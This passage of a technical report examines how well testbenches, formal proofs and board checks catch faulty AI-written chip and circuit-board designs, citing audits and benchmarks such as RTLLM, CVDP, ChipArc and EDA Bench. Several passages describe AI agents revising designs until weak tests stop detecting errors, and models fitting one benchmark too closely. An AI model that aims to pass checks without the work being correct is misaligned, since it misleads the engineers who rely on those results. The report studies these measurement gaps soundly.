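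| Every output bit flips | 12 | 6 | Rejects |
| The final `a` becomes 0 | 0 | 9 | Rejects |
| `a > 9` becomes `a > 10` | 3 | 9 | Accepts |
| `>` becomes `>=` | 3 | 9 | Accepts |

The testbench rejects three of the five mutants, a score of 60%. The mutant with `a > 10` passes because the tests never try the input 10, for which it outputs 10 instead of 9. The mutant with `>=` is harmless. It treats only the input 9 differently, and both branches output 9 for that input, so no test could detect the change. Engineers call this an equivalent mutant. Leaving it out raises the score to three out of four, or 75%, and adding the input 10 to the testbench raises it to 100%.

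Even then, the testbench would accept a circuit that outputs 0 when the input is 15, because it never tries 15. The mutation score doesn't reflect this gap because it depends on which faults the engineer inserts, and none of the mutants had this one. The score is also meaningful only if the expected values are right.

Coverage and mutation scores can differ widely. In *VeriBugBench*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted faults into 45 open-source Verilog projects. The projects' own testbenches ran 73.6% of the lines on average but exposed only 36% of the mutants. One memory testbench, which wrote to address zero and read it back 100 times, exposed 22 of 86 mutants. The 36% understates the testbenches' quality because the total includes equivalent mutants and apparently some that didn't compile.

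### Testbenches that miss an inverted output

*GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) applied mutation testing to RTLLM v2.0, a widely used collection of 50 Verilog tasks for language models. Each task comes with a reference design and a testbench. Bhadra first ran every testbench on its own reference design and excluded four tasks that failed. Two of them used language features that the open-source simulator doesn't support, and one had a testbench that read the clock at the same instant the design changed it. In the fourth, the reference design was a divider that gave a wrong answer for 123 divided by 123.

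For the other 46 designs, the median mutation score was 74.0%. Thirteen testbenches rejected every mutant, while 33 (72%) scored below 95%, the minimum Bhadra had set for his own separate benchmark. Pooling all 775 mutants gives a lower score of 56.8%, because the designs with the most mutants tended to have the weakest tests. The median score was 100% in the third of designs with the fewest mutants and 61.4% in the third with the most.

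Three testbenches scored zero. One was for an 8-bit adder with only one mutant, but that mutant inverted the sum, and a testbench that accepts an inverted sum isn't testing the addition. The testbench for a square-wave generator missed all six of its mutants, including two with an inverted output. The third zero, for an edge detector, is weaker evidence of a poor testbench, because all ten mutants had the same type of fault, a register that keeps its old value when it should take a new one.

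That type of fault makes up 47% of the mutants in the audit, so a different mix would have given different scores. Bhadra also didn't remove equivalent mutants, so the true scores are probably somewhat higher, but neither problem explains the inverted outputs.

Bhadra's own benchmark, also named GateTruth, has 60 design tasks whose testbenches had to score at least 95%. An earlier version of the paper reported that all 60 met this threshold, but the corrected number is 46. The reasons for the correction show how a measure of test quality can be wrong.

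The project had revised ten of the testbenches specifically to reach 95%. Their median score before the revision was 77.5%, close to the RTLLM median, and only three of the ten reach 95% today. The project had met its target partly by dropping mutants that someone had judged equivalent. When Bhadra restored 72 dropped mutants from 12 tasks, the testbenches rejected 36, which proves that those 36 were not equivalent. The other 36 passed, but nobody has shown that they are harmless.

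The scoring program had two more faults. It gave testbenches credit for mutants that didn't compile and for mutants that only a separate proof tool had caught. If the hidden test files were missing, every mutant failed with a setup error, which the program counted as a rejection. Bhadra reproduced this on one task and got a score of 11 out of 11 from a testbench that had never run. The program now runs the unmodified design first and stops if that design fails.

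### ChipArc's audit of passing designs

Mutation scores measure how good the tests are, so finding out how many AI-written designs are wrong despite passing requires a stronger check on the designs themselves. Bhadra could not audit CVDP, because NVIDIA withholds the reference designs to keep them out of models' training data.

Wang and colleagues, most of them at the chip research institute imec, found a way around this. Their system, ChipArc, has a language model write and repair Verilog while an ordinary program runs the benchmark's tests, keeps a repair only if the test results improve, and stops at the first pass. With the model Kimi K3, ChipArc passed 448 of 469 CVDP tasks, or 96%. The team then looked for errors in its own passing designs and used four kinds of reference:

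- the original code, for 39 tasks that asked for an improvement without a change in behaviour
- the file as it was before NVIDIA inserted a bug, for 46 repair tasks in large projects
- a second AI-written design that had also passed, for 23 tasks
- the original code with the requested change excluded from the comparison, for 119 modification and debugging tasks

Of the 448 designs, 216 had at least one reference, and some had more than one. For most of these, the researchers used bounded model checking. A proof tool gave the design and its reference the same inputs and searched for any input sequence that made their outputs differ within 20 clock cycles after reset. The researchers ignored differences that came only from registers without a starting value, and they reproduced the rest in simulation. They accepted a finding of no difference only if the outputs had changed during the 20 cycles,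 because two circuits that are still starting up would otherwise look the same.

A design can differ from the reference without being wrong, since a specification can leave some behaviour open. The researchers therefore checked each difference against the specification and counted the design as wrong only if the input was allowed and the specification defined the output at that moment. They left out two disputed cases.

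| Part of CVDP | Passed | Had a reference | Found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic, 92 tasks | 89 | 47 | 4 |
| Non-agentic, 302 tasks | 286 | 123 | 14 |
| Large projects, 75 tasks | 73 | 46 | 13 |
| Total | 448 | 216 | 31 |

Some of the errors were serious. One design was meant to be a repaired network packet receiver but still contained the inserted bug, so it flagged every valid packet as an error. Another, a processor core, raised an exception on every store instruction whose address offset had a particular bit set. A milder error made one design sometimes empty its pipeline unnecessarily, which slowed it down but didn't affect its results.

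The share of designs found to be wrong depends heavily on how thoroughly the researchers could check them. Of the 31 wrong designs, 28 came from the 216 with a reference (13%) and only 3 from the 232 without one (1.3%). The tasks in the two groups differ, but the gap is more likely to come from the weaker check on the second group than from better designs. The share was even higher for the first three kinds of reference, where 21 of the 71 comparisons with a definite verdict (30%) revealed a wrong design. The 30% isn't a failure rate for the 448 designs, because some of the wrong designs came from the second AI run and another 37 comparisons gave no definite verdict. If all 37 of those designs were right, the share would be 19%.

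### Why the tests passed them

Wang and colleagues found the three wrong designs without a reference by repeating the benchmark's own tests. CVDP runs each testbench once, but they ran 399 designs with 40 different seeds each. A stopwatch that had passed CVDP's single run failed on 21 of the 40, so its original pass was luck. If every submission used a new seed, an agent that submitted this stopwatch unchanged five times would have a 96% chance of passing at least once.

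Wang and colleagues also measured the CVDP testbenches by mutation. They had no official reference designs to mutate, so they inserted faults into designs that had passed and used the proof tool to remove equivalent mutants. Across 189 designs, the testbenches rejected 74% of 1,282 mutants, so their false-accept rate for these faults was 26%. The researchers checked 40 of the accepted mutants by hand or tool, and 39 misbehaved on inputs that the specification allows.

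Six testbenches would pass any design. One compared its own Python model of the circuit with itself. Others detected mismatches but only logged them. Many testbenches tested only one configuration of an adjustable design, or held each input steady for several cycles, which hides faults that appear only when inputs change quickly. Some used too few random values.

ChipBench, a smaller benchmark that does publish its reference designs, did better. Its testbenches rejected 93% of the mutants on average, though one, for a set of processor registers, rejected just 35%. Only 1 of 39 passing designs was wrong.

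Short tests would have caught most of the errors. Counting the second run, the audit found 34 wrong CVDP designs, and the researchers wrote new tests that expose the errors in 25 of them, each in 3 to 39 clock cycles. With these tests added, ChipArc's result fell from 286 to 275 on the non-agentic tasks and from 73 to 64 on the large projects. On the 92 agentic tasks, its average over three runs fell by 1.3 tasks, and two competing systems lost 0.7 and 1.0. The ranking stayed the same, even though the new tests target ChipArc's errors and may miss errors that only the other systems make.

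### How far the figures carry

Mutants are only a stand-in for the errors that AI systems make. A typical mutant changes one spot in a working circuit, whereas a model that misreads a specification may get the whole circuit wrong. Meng and colleagues tried to make their mutants realistic by deriving them from 1,298 bug fixes in real Verilog projects. Faulty expressions, such as a wrong operator, made up about 43% of both the real edits and the mutants, but faulty declarations made up 26% of the real edits and only 1.4% of the mutants. Nobody has shown that AI errors have the same mix as these ordinary bug fixes.

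Testbenches may do worse on AI designs than on mutants, because a system such as ChipArc revises its designs until the tests detect no errors. ChipArc's first drafts passed 182 of the 302 non-agentic tasks, and further drafts and repairs brought the total to 286. If the tests catch 74 of 100 faulty drafts and the agent repairs all 74, the other 26 are still faulty, and all of them pass.

The count of 31 wrong designs is a lower bound for this set, because more than half of the designs had no reference and the search stopped after 20 cycles. It would have missed a counter that fails after a thousand cycles, for example. However, the verdicts depend on the researchers' own reading of the specifications. All 448 designs also came from one system using one model, and a different model could do better or worse.

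Benchmark tests are also much less thorough than the verification of a commercial chip, where engineers write tests for months and run them with many seeds. The best industry figures come from a regular survey by Siemens EDA, which sells verification software. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens EDA, 2026) found that only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported that the first manufactured version was good enough for production, known as first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. The success rate is low even though verification takes roughly half of project time, according to the survey's summary, *2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens EDA, 2026).

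Not all of the other 95% of projects had a logic error that simulation missed. Logic errors remain a major cause of repeat manufacturing runs, but respondents also blamed firmware, power, timing, clocks, safety and security. The sample of 320 chip engineers over-represents those working on processors and AI accelerators, which are hard to verify. The study's lead quotes a historical rate of around 30% in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, but that and other older figures predate a change in how Siemens EDA recruited participants.

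The survey asked engineers who work on FPGAs, chips that can be reconfigured after manufacture, how many non-trivial bugs had escaped into production. This question is closer to what the audits measured. According to Siemens EDA's *Part 2* (2022), only 16% of projects had no such bugs, and logic or functional flaws were the leading cause. Siemens EDA reports that such escapes have risen since.

These are rates for whole projects, while ChipArc's 7% is mostly a rate for single modules or small changes, so comparing them can't show whether AI-written code is worse than human code. The project rates are compatible with a low error rate per module, because a project can contain many modules. If a chip had 50 modules, each with an independent 7% chance of a hidden fault, the chance of at least one fault would be 97%. Testing the modules together would find some of those faults. It can also reveal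 failures that no single module contains, and Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) warns that a product can still fail this way after every block has passed its own checks.

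## What does formal verification add, and where does it stop?

Formal verification replaces a testbench's sample of inputs with a proof that covers every input the engineers allow. The usual tool is a SAT solver, a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that no such values exist. The two main ways to turn a question about a circuit into such a formula are equivalence checking, which compares two designs, and bounded model checking, which searches a fixed number of clock cycles for a broken rule.

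### Equivalence checking on an adder

An adder works column by column, as people do on paper. In each column it adds one bit from each number, A and B, and the carry C from the column before. The carry it passes on should be 1 if at least two of the three are 1:

```verilog
assign cout = (A & B) | (B & C) | (A & C);
```

Mali and Karfa (2026), in *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, describe a faulty version with `&` in place of the second `|`:

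```verilog
assign cout = (A & B) | ((B & C) & (A & C));
```

The tool compares the two by joining them into a single circuit, called a miter. Both halves receive the same A, B and C, and an extra gate outputs 1 if their carries differ. The solver then searches for inputs that make this gate output 1.

The solver can use deduction to find an input on which the two carries differ. If A and B are both 1, both carries are 1, so a difference needs A or B to be 0. The faulty carry is then 0, so the correct one has to be 1, which requires C to be 1 and exactly one of A and B to be 1. The solver returns, say, A = 1, B = 0, C = 1. If the designer fixes the typing error, the same deductions end in a contradiction, which proves that the two circuits are equivalent.

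Eight possible inputs are few enough to try one by one. Solvers can often compare circuits with far too many possible inputs to simulate, because each deduction rules out many inputs at once.

Registers complicate this. The simplest method treats their contents as extra inputs, so the tool compares only the logic between registers. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) describes LOCA, a system that normally works this way. The method can raise a false alarm if two circuits differ only for register contents that never occur. LOCA then switches to sequential equivalence checking, which accounts for the values the registers can actually reach.

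### Bounded model checking on a counter

The faulty counter from the discussion of rule checks should run from 0 to 9, but it returns to 0 only after reaching 10. Suppose an engineer writes the rule that the count never exceeds 9. The tool makes one copy of the counter's logic for each clock cycle and feeds the result of each copy into the next, which engineers call unrolling. If *c*₀ = 0 is the count after the initial reset and *r*ₜ is the reset input in cycle *t*, each copy adds one line to the formula:

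**cₜ₊₁ = 0 if rₜ = 1 or cₜ ≥ 10; otherwise cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + 1**

The solver searches for sequences of reset inputs that push the count above 9 within *k* cycles. It finds none for *k* = 9 and exactly one for *k* = 10, in which reset stays at 0 for all ten cycles. A random test that set reset to 1 half the time would hit this sequence in about one of every thousand ten-cycle runs.

Biere, Clarke and colleagues, who introduced bounded model checking in 1999, point out that it produces counterexamples of minimal length, which are easier to debug. In a later tutorial, *Bounded Model Checking Using Satisfiability Solving* (2001), Clarke, Biere and colleagues add that the method is incomplete, because a search that finds no counterexample within *k* cycles usually doesn't rule one out at cycle *k* + 1.

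Induction can close this gap. If the designer corrects the counter to return to 0 from 9, the tool can prove that the count starts at 9 or below and that any count of 9 or below leads to another one, so the count never exceeds 9, however long the circuit runs. When one step isn't enough, the tool can use k-induction, which assumes that the rule has held for *k* cycles in a row and proves that it holds in the next. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) combines the two methods to repair AI-written code. A language model gets the solver's counterexample to guide the repair, which counts as correct only after a proof by k-induction.

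Formal tools have a good record on rare failures. In *Unleash the Power of Formal for Post Silicon Debugging*, engineers at the chipmaker NXP report a deadlock that took up to 20 hours to appear on the finished chip. A formal tool found it in 73 seconds, though the engineers already knew there was a failure to look for. The tutorial by Clarke and colleagues describes a more telling case, a nearly finished AT&T communications controller in which nobody expected errors. Researchers wrote six properties for it within five hours. Five held, and the sixth exposed a bug that would have slowed or lost transmissions.

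### A start pulse that no test had sent

Wang and colleagues, who audited ChipArc's passing designs, also used the system to make an encryption accelerator smaller and faster. For that work they added a formal verification stage. The benchmark's tests ran the accelerator at four number widths and checked every answer bit for bit, and the team also had a 24-test regression suite. Neither found a fault in how the circuit started and finished a job.

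The formal stage checked that, for every legal input sequence up to a set depth, the circuit followed its protocol and gave the same results as the version ChipArc had started from. The depth was twice the longest measured running time plus eight cycles. A design whose slowest job took 60 cycles would be searched to 128 cycles, long enough for a second job to follow the first.

The bug occurred after the circuit finished a job, while it waited for its start signal to fall before returning to idle. If a new one-cycle start pulse arrived during that wait, the circuit ignored it and left its "done" flags high. A processor waiting for the second answer could then have read the first one again. The benchmark's tests always left several cycles between jobs, so they never produced this timing. The solver produced a twelve-step counterexample that did, and an eight-line repair made the circuit restart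 on the pulse. The repaired design passed both the tests and the formal stage.

Formal proof clearly found something here that simulation had missed, but this stage proved less about the encryption itself. It compared the design with a reference version that was also AI-written, so it could not catch a wrong output that both versions produced. Simulation was still the basis for confidence that the outputs were correct.

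### The cycle bound and the size of the design

A 50-cycle search covers the first 50 nanoseconds of operation for a chip running at one gigahertz. A fault that appears when an 8-bit counter first overflows takes about 256 cycles to reach, and one that depends on a 32-bit counter can take over four billion. For any finite circuit, a bounded search over enough cycles is a full proof, but the number of cycles needed can grow exponentially with the number of registers.

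The number of possible states grows just as fast, because each one-bit register doubles it. According to Clarke and colleagues, the first model checkers, which listed states one by one, could handle fewer than a million states, or about twenty registers. ChipArc's final accelerator is a small circuit, but its 185 registers can hold about 5 × 10⁵⁵ combinations of values. Solvers don't list these combinations, but they still can't handle large designs.

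One remedy is to divide the circuit. LOCA proves most of its rewrites piece by piece and needs only two final proofs over the whole design. Together, these two proofs took a median of 2 seconds and a maximum of 251 seconds. According to the paper, sequential proofs still limit design size.

When a solver runs out of time, the result is unknown. *Verify the Verifier* (2026), which describes a system for finding bugs that a project's testbench misses, sets such results aside. That is reasonable in a bug search, but an acceptance check that did the same would let through the designs that are hardest to analyse. ChipArc never counts an unknown result as a pass.

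When Ghorab and colleagues built NotSoTiny, their benchmark of modules from community chips, they first used a standard proof setup to compare every original module with itself. Any circuit is equivalent to itself, so all 3,062 modules should have passed, but only 1,114 did, and the team dropped the rest. Some probably failed because the general script didn't suit them, not because they were too large. Either way, a benchmark built like this leans towards designs that the proof tool handles easily.

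### Assumptions that exclude real inputs

A solver tries every input sequence, including ones that the surrounding system would never send. Engineers exclude those with assumptions, such as this one in SystemVerilog, the extended form of Verilog used for writing properties:

```systemverilog
assume property (@(posedge clk) done |-> !start);
```

This line tells the tool to assume that `start` is always 0 while `done` is 1. An engineer might add it believing that the software always waits before it starts a new job. For a circuit like ChipArc's accelerator, the line would rule out the new start pulse and remove the counterexample without changing the circuit. If the software does send a pulse that early, the chip fails in a case that the proof excluded.

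Assumptions about starting values are easier to miss. The checking script in *VeriThoughts* (Yubeaton, Nakkab and colleagues, 2025) sets every register to zero before it searches 50 steps. A real register without a reset can start at 0 or 1, so the script could accept a design that works only if its registers start at zero.

If two assumptions contradict each other, no input satisfies both, and the tool can then "prove" anything. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports the same problem in mathematics. An AI system translated a published statement about certain integrals into a formal language, and the translation passed a check for faithfulness. A later review of the proof found that the assumptions contradicted each other. The project now replaces the conclusion with a meaningless one and checks whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof did not depend on the original conclusion.

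### Properties that pass because nothing happens

An assertion often has a trigger and a consequence. *LASA* (2025), which describes a system that writes security properties for chips, gives this example (shortened here):

```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
  (validCounter > 1) |=> (validCounter == $past(validCounter) - 1));
```

The assertion requires that whenever the counter is above 1, its value in the next cycle is one lower. If a fault keeps the counter stuck at 0 or 1, the counter is never above 1, so the assertion is never false and the tool reports it as proven. Engineers call this a vacuous pass. Here the design passes because of its fault, since a working counter would have exceeded 1 and been checked.

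The test for this is a cover property, which instructs the tool to find any input sequence that makes the trigger happen:

```systemverilog
cover property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst) validCounter > 1);
```

If a formal verification tool proves that an assertion's trigger can never occur, the assertion has checked nothing. The commercial tool in *Verify the Verifier* runs this test, called vacuity checking, on every assertion. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the idea to research from 2001 and describes it as a standard step in commercial tools.

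Vacuous passes are common when language models write the assertions. Mali and Karfa tested two assertion generators on two designs and found that 244 of 905 assertions (27%) were vacuous, while the tools reported formal coverage of 70–86%. The usual cause was a trigger that named a signal missing from the design.

An assertion can be useless even if its trigger occurs. For example, if `validCounter` is unsigned, an assertion that it will be at least 0 in the next cycle can't fail, however often its trigger occurs. Catching this requires a broader test that changes parts of the assertion and checks whether the result changes.

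### Properties that nobody wrote

A counter stuck at 0 satisfies the rule that the count never exceeds 9. To exclude that case, the engineer needs a second rule that any count below 9 rises by one unless there is a reset. A solver checks only the rules it is given, so it can't detect that one is missing.

An engineer who sees only that every assertion passed can't tell how much of the design the assertions examined. Mali and Karfa gave a language model two deliberately vague descriptions of a 4-bit adder and got 15 assertions from one and 8 from the other. The tool proved all 23, but formal coverage, which measures how much of the design the properties examine, was 16% for the first set and 7.5% for the second.

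### When there is no reference design

Equivalence checking avoids the problem of missing properties because a complete reference design specifies every output. It suits jobs where a trusted version already exists. LOCA, for example, turns a network of gates back into readable RTL, so the original gates serve as the reference. A language model rewrites each piece, and a formal checker accepts or rejects it. If the rewrite still fails after two more attempts, LOCA keeps the original gates, so a weak model makes the result less readable but never incorrect.

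New designs have no such original, but a program can sometimes serve as one. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes FormalRTL, a system that treats ordinary software as the specification and revises the RTL until a checker finds the two equivalent. *FormalRTL* (2026) reports success on tasks of more than 1,000 lines of RTL, though the circuits were usually larger and slower than those designed by human engineers. The approach helps only if the software exists and is correct.

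Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues (*NoTB*, 2026) tried to do without any reference. They had four models from different developers write five designs each for the same task, grouped the designs that a formal tool proved equivalent, and took the largest group as the likely answer. They then ran the official CVDP testbenches to see how often that group was right.

| Models represented in the largest group | Tasks | Right | Wrong |
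|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 19 | 18 | 1 |
| At least three | 23 | 20 | 3 |
| At least two | 34 | 29 | 5 |
| Any number | 70 | 44 | 26 |

Agreement among all four models is good evidence that a design is right, but it covers only 27% of the tasks, probably the easier ones. With so few tasks, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. "Right" here means that the design passed the CVDP testbenches, which accepted about a quarter of the faulty mutants in the ChipArc audit.

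Formal proof improved on a simpler method, in which Alvanaki and colleagues grouped the designs by their behaviour in AI-written simulations. With that method, four-way agreement was right 84% of the time when GPT or Gemini wrote the tests, but only 43% when Claude did. In one task, the tests didn't include the input that separated four failing designs from sixteen passing ones, so all twenty ended up in one group. A formal tool would have separated them. Formal proof can't help when all four models misread a specification in the same way, because their designs are then equivalent.

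### What happened when proof replaced simulation

Several benchmarks now score AI-written RTL by equivalence checking. *RealBench* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 44.2% of the GPT-4-Turbo designs that had passed the RTLLM testbenches failed formal verification. Some of these designs may have been correct, because RTLLM's descriptions average only about 21 lines and may leave some behaviour unspecified.

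In VeriThoughts, Yubeaton and colleagues started with existing Verilog code and had one language model write a question to which that code was the answer. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, answered the question, and a solver compared its design with the original. A human expert then reviewed 50 pairs that matched and 50 that didn't.

All 50 matching pairs were fine. Of the 50 mismatches, 33 had an error only in the question, 8 only in the new design, and 9 in both. In those 33, the model had correctly built what the question asked for. For example, one question specified a reset that acts immediately, but the reset in the original code waited for the next clock tick. The solver correctly detected that the two circuits differed, but the difference came from the question.

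Yubeaton and colleagues also made a benchmark of 291 such questions and compared the results with those from VerilogEval, which uses simulation. The table gives the share of first attempts that passed.

| Model | VeriThoughts (proof) | VerilogEval (simulation) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-o3 | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.4% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 28.1% |
| VeriThoughts-14B | 78.5% | 43.7% |

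Every model scored higher under the stricter check, so a score can't be judged by the method of checking alone. The tasks were different, and the researchers allowed much longer answers on VeriThoughts (16,384 tokens, or pieces of text) than on VerilogEval (1,024). Models that reason at length may have reached the VerilogEval limit before finishing. A fair comparison would apply both checks to the same designs, as RealBench did with RTLLM.

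A benchmark can also favour models trained in a similar way. *VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee et al., 2026) tested 18 models on VerilogEval and VeriThoughts. Models that had learned from simulation results did relatively better on VerilogEval, and models trained on VeriThoughts data did well on VeriThoughts. The researchers suggest that some models fit one benchmark too closely. The benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their checkers, so this doesn't show that the models had learned to satisfy a particular kind of checker.

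### Where the trust goes

Some researchers regard proof as the strongest oversight for AI-written designs. A solver covers rare timings that no tester thought of, and, as with DRC, a plausible explanation cannot change its result. Alvanaki and colleagues found that language model judges were much less consistent. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 10.5% of the wrong designs written by Qwen and 47.9% of those written by GPT.

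The opposing view is that proof only means trusting the specification instead of the design. Someone still has to choose the properties, the assumptions and the reference, and if any of these is wrong, a wrong design can be proven correct.

Formal verification is more useful when the specification is easier to get right than the design. When an AI system rewrites a working circuit, the old circuit is the specification, and a proof that the two are equivalent is about the strongest oversight available. For a new processor, a complete specification may be as long and as error-prone as the design, but engineers can still prove individual rules. A rule such as "every start pulse begins a new job" is short enough for a person to check by reading it, and a solver can then test whether it holds across more timings than any simulation could run.

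## Do circuit-board checks catch boards that cannot work?

A board designer usually buys the components and joins their pins with copper. Whether a connection makes sense depends on facts such as what each pin does and how much voltage it tolerates. These facts are in the manufacturers' datasheets, some of which run to more than 100 pages. The standard board checks don't read datasheets, so a board that cannot work can still pass all of them. Pearce (2026), in *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test*, notes that research on generative AI for hardware has mostly dealt with chips, and the evidence on boards is thinner.

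### How ERC and DRC work on a board

An electrical rule check (ERC) works from pin types. Whoever draws a component's schematic symbol labels each pin as an input, an output, a power input, a power output, a passive pin and so on. The checker looks up the pin types on each net in a table of allowed combinations. Two outputs on one net are an error, while an output and an input are fine. ERC also reports unconnected pins and power inputs on a net that has no power source.

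The design rule check (DRC) measures the copper and drilled holes, much as it measures shapes on a chip. Board tools usually also compare the copper with the netlist, so they report any connection in the schematic that has no trace on the board.

These checks catch a forgotten ground pin or a trace that touches its neighbour. The faults in this table normally get past both:

| Fault | Example | Why ERC and DRC accept it |
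|---|---|---|
| Swapped pins of a compatible type | The clock and data wires of a two-wire bus change places | Both pins have the same type |
| Wrong supply voltage | A 3.3-volt signal drives a 1.8-volt input | Pin types carry no voltages |
| Missing pull-up resistor | An output that can only pull its wire low has nothing to pull it high | The table allows this output on an input |
| Wrong footprint | The pads fit a different package of the same chip | DRC measures the pads, not the part that will sit on them |
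| Poor signal integrity | A fast signal crosses a gap in the ground layer beneath it | The trace is wide enough and far enough from others |

An engineer can write extra rules for some of these, but has to take the numbers from the datasheets first.

### A fault worked through

Suppose a board has a voltage regulator that should supply 3.3 volts to a microcontroller. Two resistors feed part of the regulator's output back to one of its pins, and the regulator adjusts the output until that pin reaches a fixed reference voltage. The output is then:

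**output voltage = reference voltage × (1 + R₁ / R₂)**

With a reference of 0.8 volts, R₁ = 31.6 kilohms and R₂ = 10 kilohms, the output is 0.8 × 4.16, or about 3.3 volts. Suppose the regulator is out of stock, and the designer picks a replacement with the same pins but a reference of 1.25 volts. If the resistors stay the same, the output becomes 1.25 × 4.16 = 5.2 volts.

ERC accepts the new schematic because no connection has changed. A power output still feeds the microcontroller's power input, and the feedback pin still joins two resistors. The net may even be named "3V3", but ERC treats the name as a label and never calculates the voltage. DRC accepts the board because the copper is the same as before. If the microcontroller tolerates at most 4 volts, the first power-up will probably destroy it.

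A circuit simulation would show the 5.2 volts if the engineer used a model of the new regulator rather than the old one. A language model that confuses two similar regulators could make the same mistake.

### Testing boards at their connectors

*EDA Bench* (2026) measures how often AI-made boards would work. It has 35 tasks, each based on a public hardware project, from a small USB-C breakout board to a large carrier board for a computer module. An AI agent gets a description of the board and must produce a complete KiCad project, including the routed copper. KiCad is an open-source program for drawing schematics and boards. The agent can run KiCad's checks and search the web. Its workspace doesn't contain the original project, but the agent may find it online.

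The scorer reads the finished layout, works out which pads the copper joins, and matches the board's connectors with those the task requires. It then builds a circuit simulation, applies signals at some connector pins and measures what arrives at others. Parts inside the board can differ from the original as long as the behaviour at the connectors is right. Some faults cap the score, including short circuits, missing copper, swapped connector pins and chips without power. In the overall score, the hardest tasks count five times as much as the easiest.

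The researchers tested the scorer on boards whose quality they already knew. All 35 original designs scored 100%. They made a broken version of each by removing its active circuitry or, if it had none, its external connections. No broken version scored above 15%. Another 162 boards with inserted faults, such as unrouted nets or signal pads tied to ground, also scored low, as they should. Renaming the connectors on the USB-C board left its score at 100%, a plausible change in trace width kept it at 85% or more, and implausibly thin traces lowered it to 35% or less.

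These controls are good evidence that the scorer rejects badly broken boards. They are weaker evidence that it accepts a correct board that differs from the original, because every high-scoring control was an original design or a lightly edited copy of one. None of the controls was a working board that a second engineer had designed independently. The researchers had not yet validated the inserted faults that swap connector pins or cut a chip's power.

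The table gives the results for agents with web access. A project counts as "built" if the scorer could read and evaluate it.

| Model and reasoning effort | Projects built (of 35) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, low | 31 | 1.24% |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 35 | 2.79% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 11 | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 21 | 4.58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 1 | 1.13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 0 | 0% |

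At medium effort, GPT-5.5 built every project but scored 2.79%. The best run built 21 projects, and their boards averaged about 8%, which is within the range of the deliberately broken controls. Common faults included required nets split into separate pieces of copper, connector pads that led nowhere, signals on the wrong connector pins, and missing circuitry. The version of *EDA Bench* at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, says a recurring failure of engineering agents is that their boards can look plausible without working electrically.

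ERC and DRC would catch some of these faults. DRC finds touching traces, and it finds a split net if the schematic shows the pieces as connected. If the schematic puts a signal on the wrong connector pin or leaves out a voltage converter, neither check has a correct version to compare it with. The results list built projects and scores but not how many boards passed ERC and DRC, so they don't give a false-accept rate for either check.

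The scores may understate what the agents could do. The published averages imply that the best run scored only about 1.4% on the seven easiest tasks but 13.75% on the four medium ones, which is odd if difficulty explains the failures. Perhaps the agents misunderstood what the simple boards' connectors had to look like, or the scorer couldn't match the connectors. Without web access, GPT-5.5 built no projects at any of the three effort levels tested, so the runs with access probably depended heavily on material the agents found online. Each setting had only one full run, and the researchers don't claim that the model ranking is reliable.

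The scores date from May 2026, and these models are no longer the best available. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and says Astra can do electrical engineering by operating a computer. No EDA Bench scores for the newer models appear to be public.

### A benchmark where models score about 70%

GPT-6 Astra does have a far higher score on another benchmark, EEBench. Quilter's *Can LLMs Design PCBs?* (2026) reports a score of 69.3%, give or take 10 points, about the same as Claude Opus 5. EEBench sets 13 analogue and digital circuit design tasks and simulates the resulting circuits. Technical performance makes up 65% of the score, and the cost of the parts compared with a reference design makes up the other 35%.

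If the score is a simple weighted average, a model could reach 69.3% with perfect circuits that cost far too much, or with the cheapest possible parts and a technical score of 53%. An engineer who wants to know whether the circuits work would need to see the technical and cost scores separately.

EEBench and this account of it both come from companies with products to sell. The company behind EEBench makes atopile, a tool for describing circuit boards in code, which is intended partly for AI agents. Its finding that conventional design tools understate models' knowledge of electronics favours a code-based tool. Quilter, the source of this account, sells an AI system for board layout that isn't a language model, and it argues that language models are poorly suited to layout.

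The gap between 69.3% and 4.58% probably exists mainly because the benchmarks test different tasks. EEBench stops at the circuit design, and its makers acknowledge that it doesn't yet test layout, manufacture or getting a finished product to run. On EDA Bench, an agent has to choose the circuit, put the right signals on the right connector pins, place the parts and route the copper, and one short circuit can ruin the result. EEBench also rewards a cheap design, whereas EDA Bench caps the score of a board with a serious fault.

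Astra is newer than GPT-5.5, which may explain part of the difference. But GPT-5.4, which is slightly older than GPT-5.5, did well when it only had to draw the schematic, which suggests that the newer model isn't the main reason. In *PCBSchemaGen* (Zou, Han and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 designed schematics for 62 tasks, with up to three rounds of repair, and 94% of its attempts passed the paper's checker. That checker differs from both benchmarks' scorers, though, so determining how much each cause contributes would require running the same model on EEBench and EDA Bench.

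### Turning datasheets into rules

The checker in PCBSchemaGen is meant to supply some of the knowledge that ERC lacks. A language model reads a chip's datasheet and assigns each pin one of 32 roles, such as the gate of a power transistor or the feedback pin of a regulator. It then fills in templates to produce rules, such as that two particular pins must never share a net or that a certain pin must not be left open. Ordinary code checks designs against those rules, so the same design always gets the same verdict.

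The checker's results therefore depend partly on how accurately the language model extracts each pin's role. In an audit of 482 pins, the model found 89% of the correct roles, and 93% of the roles it assigned were right. Automatic checks and human corrections raised both figures to 99%. A wrong role can make the checker reject a good connection or accept a bad one.

The checker has five layers:

- basic electrical rules, such as keeping power and ground apart
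- power rules, such as requiring a resistor between a driver chip and the transistor it switches
- compatibility between the roles of all pins on a net
- connection patterns for particular kinds of chip, including pull-up resistors
- the overall arrangement of certain standard circuits

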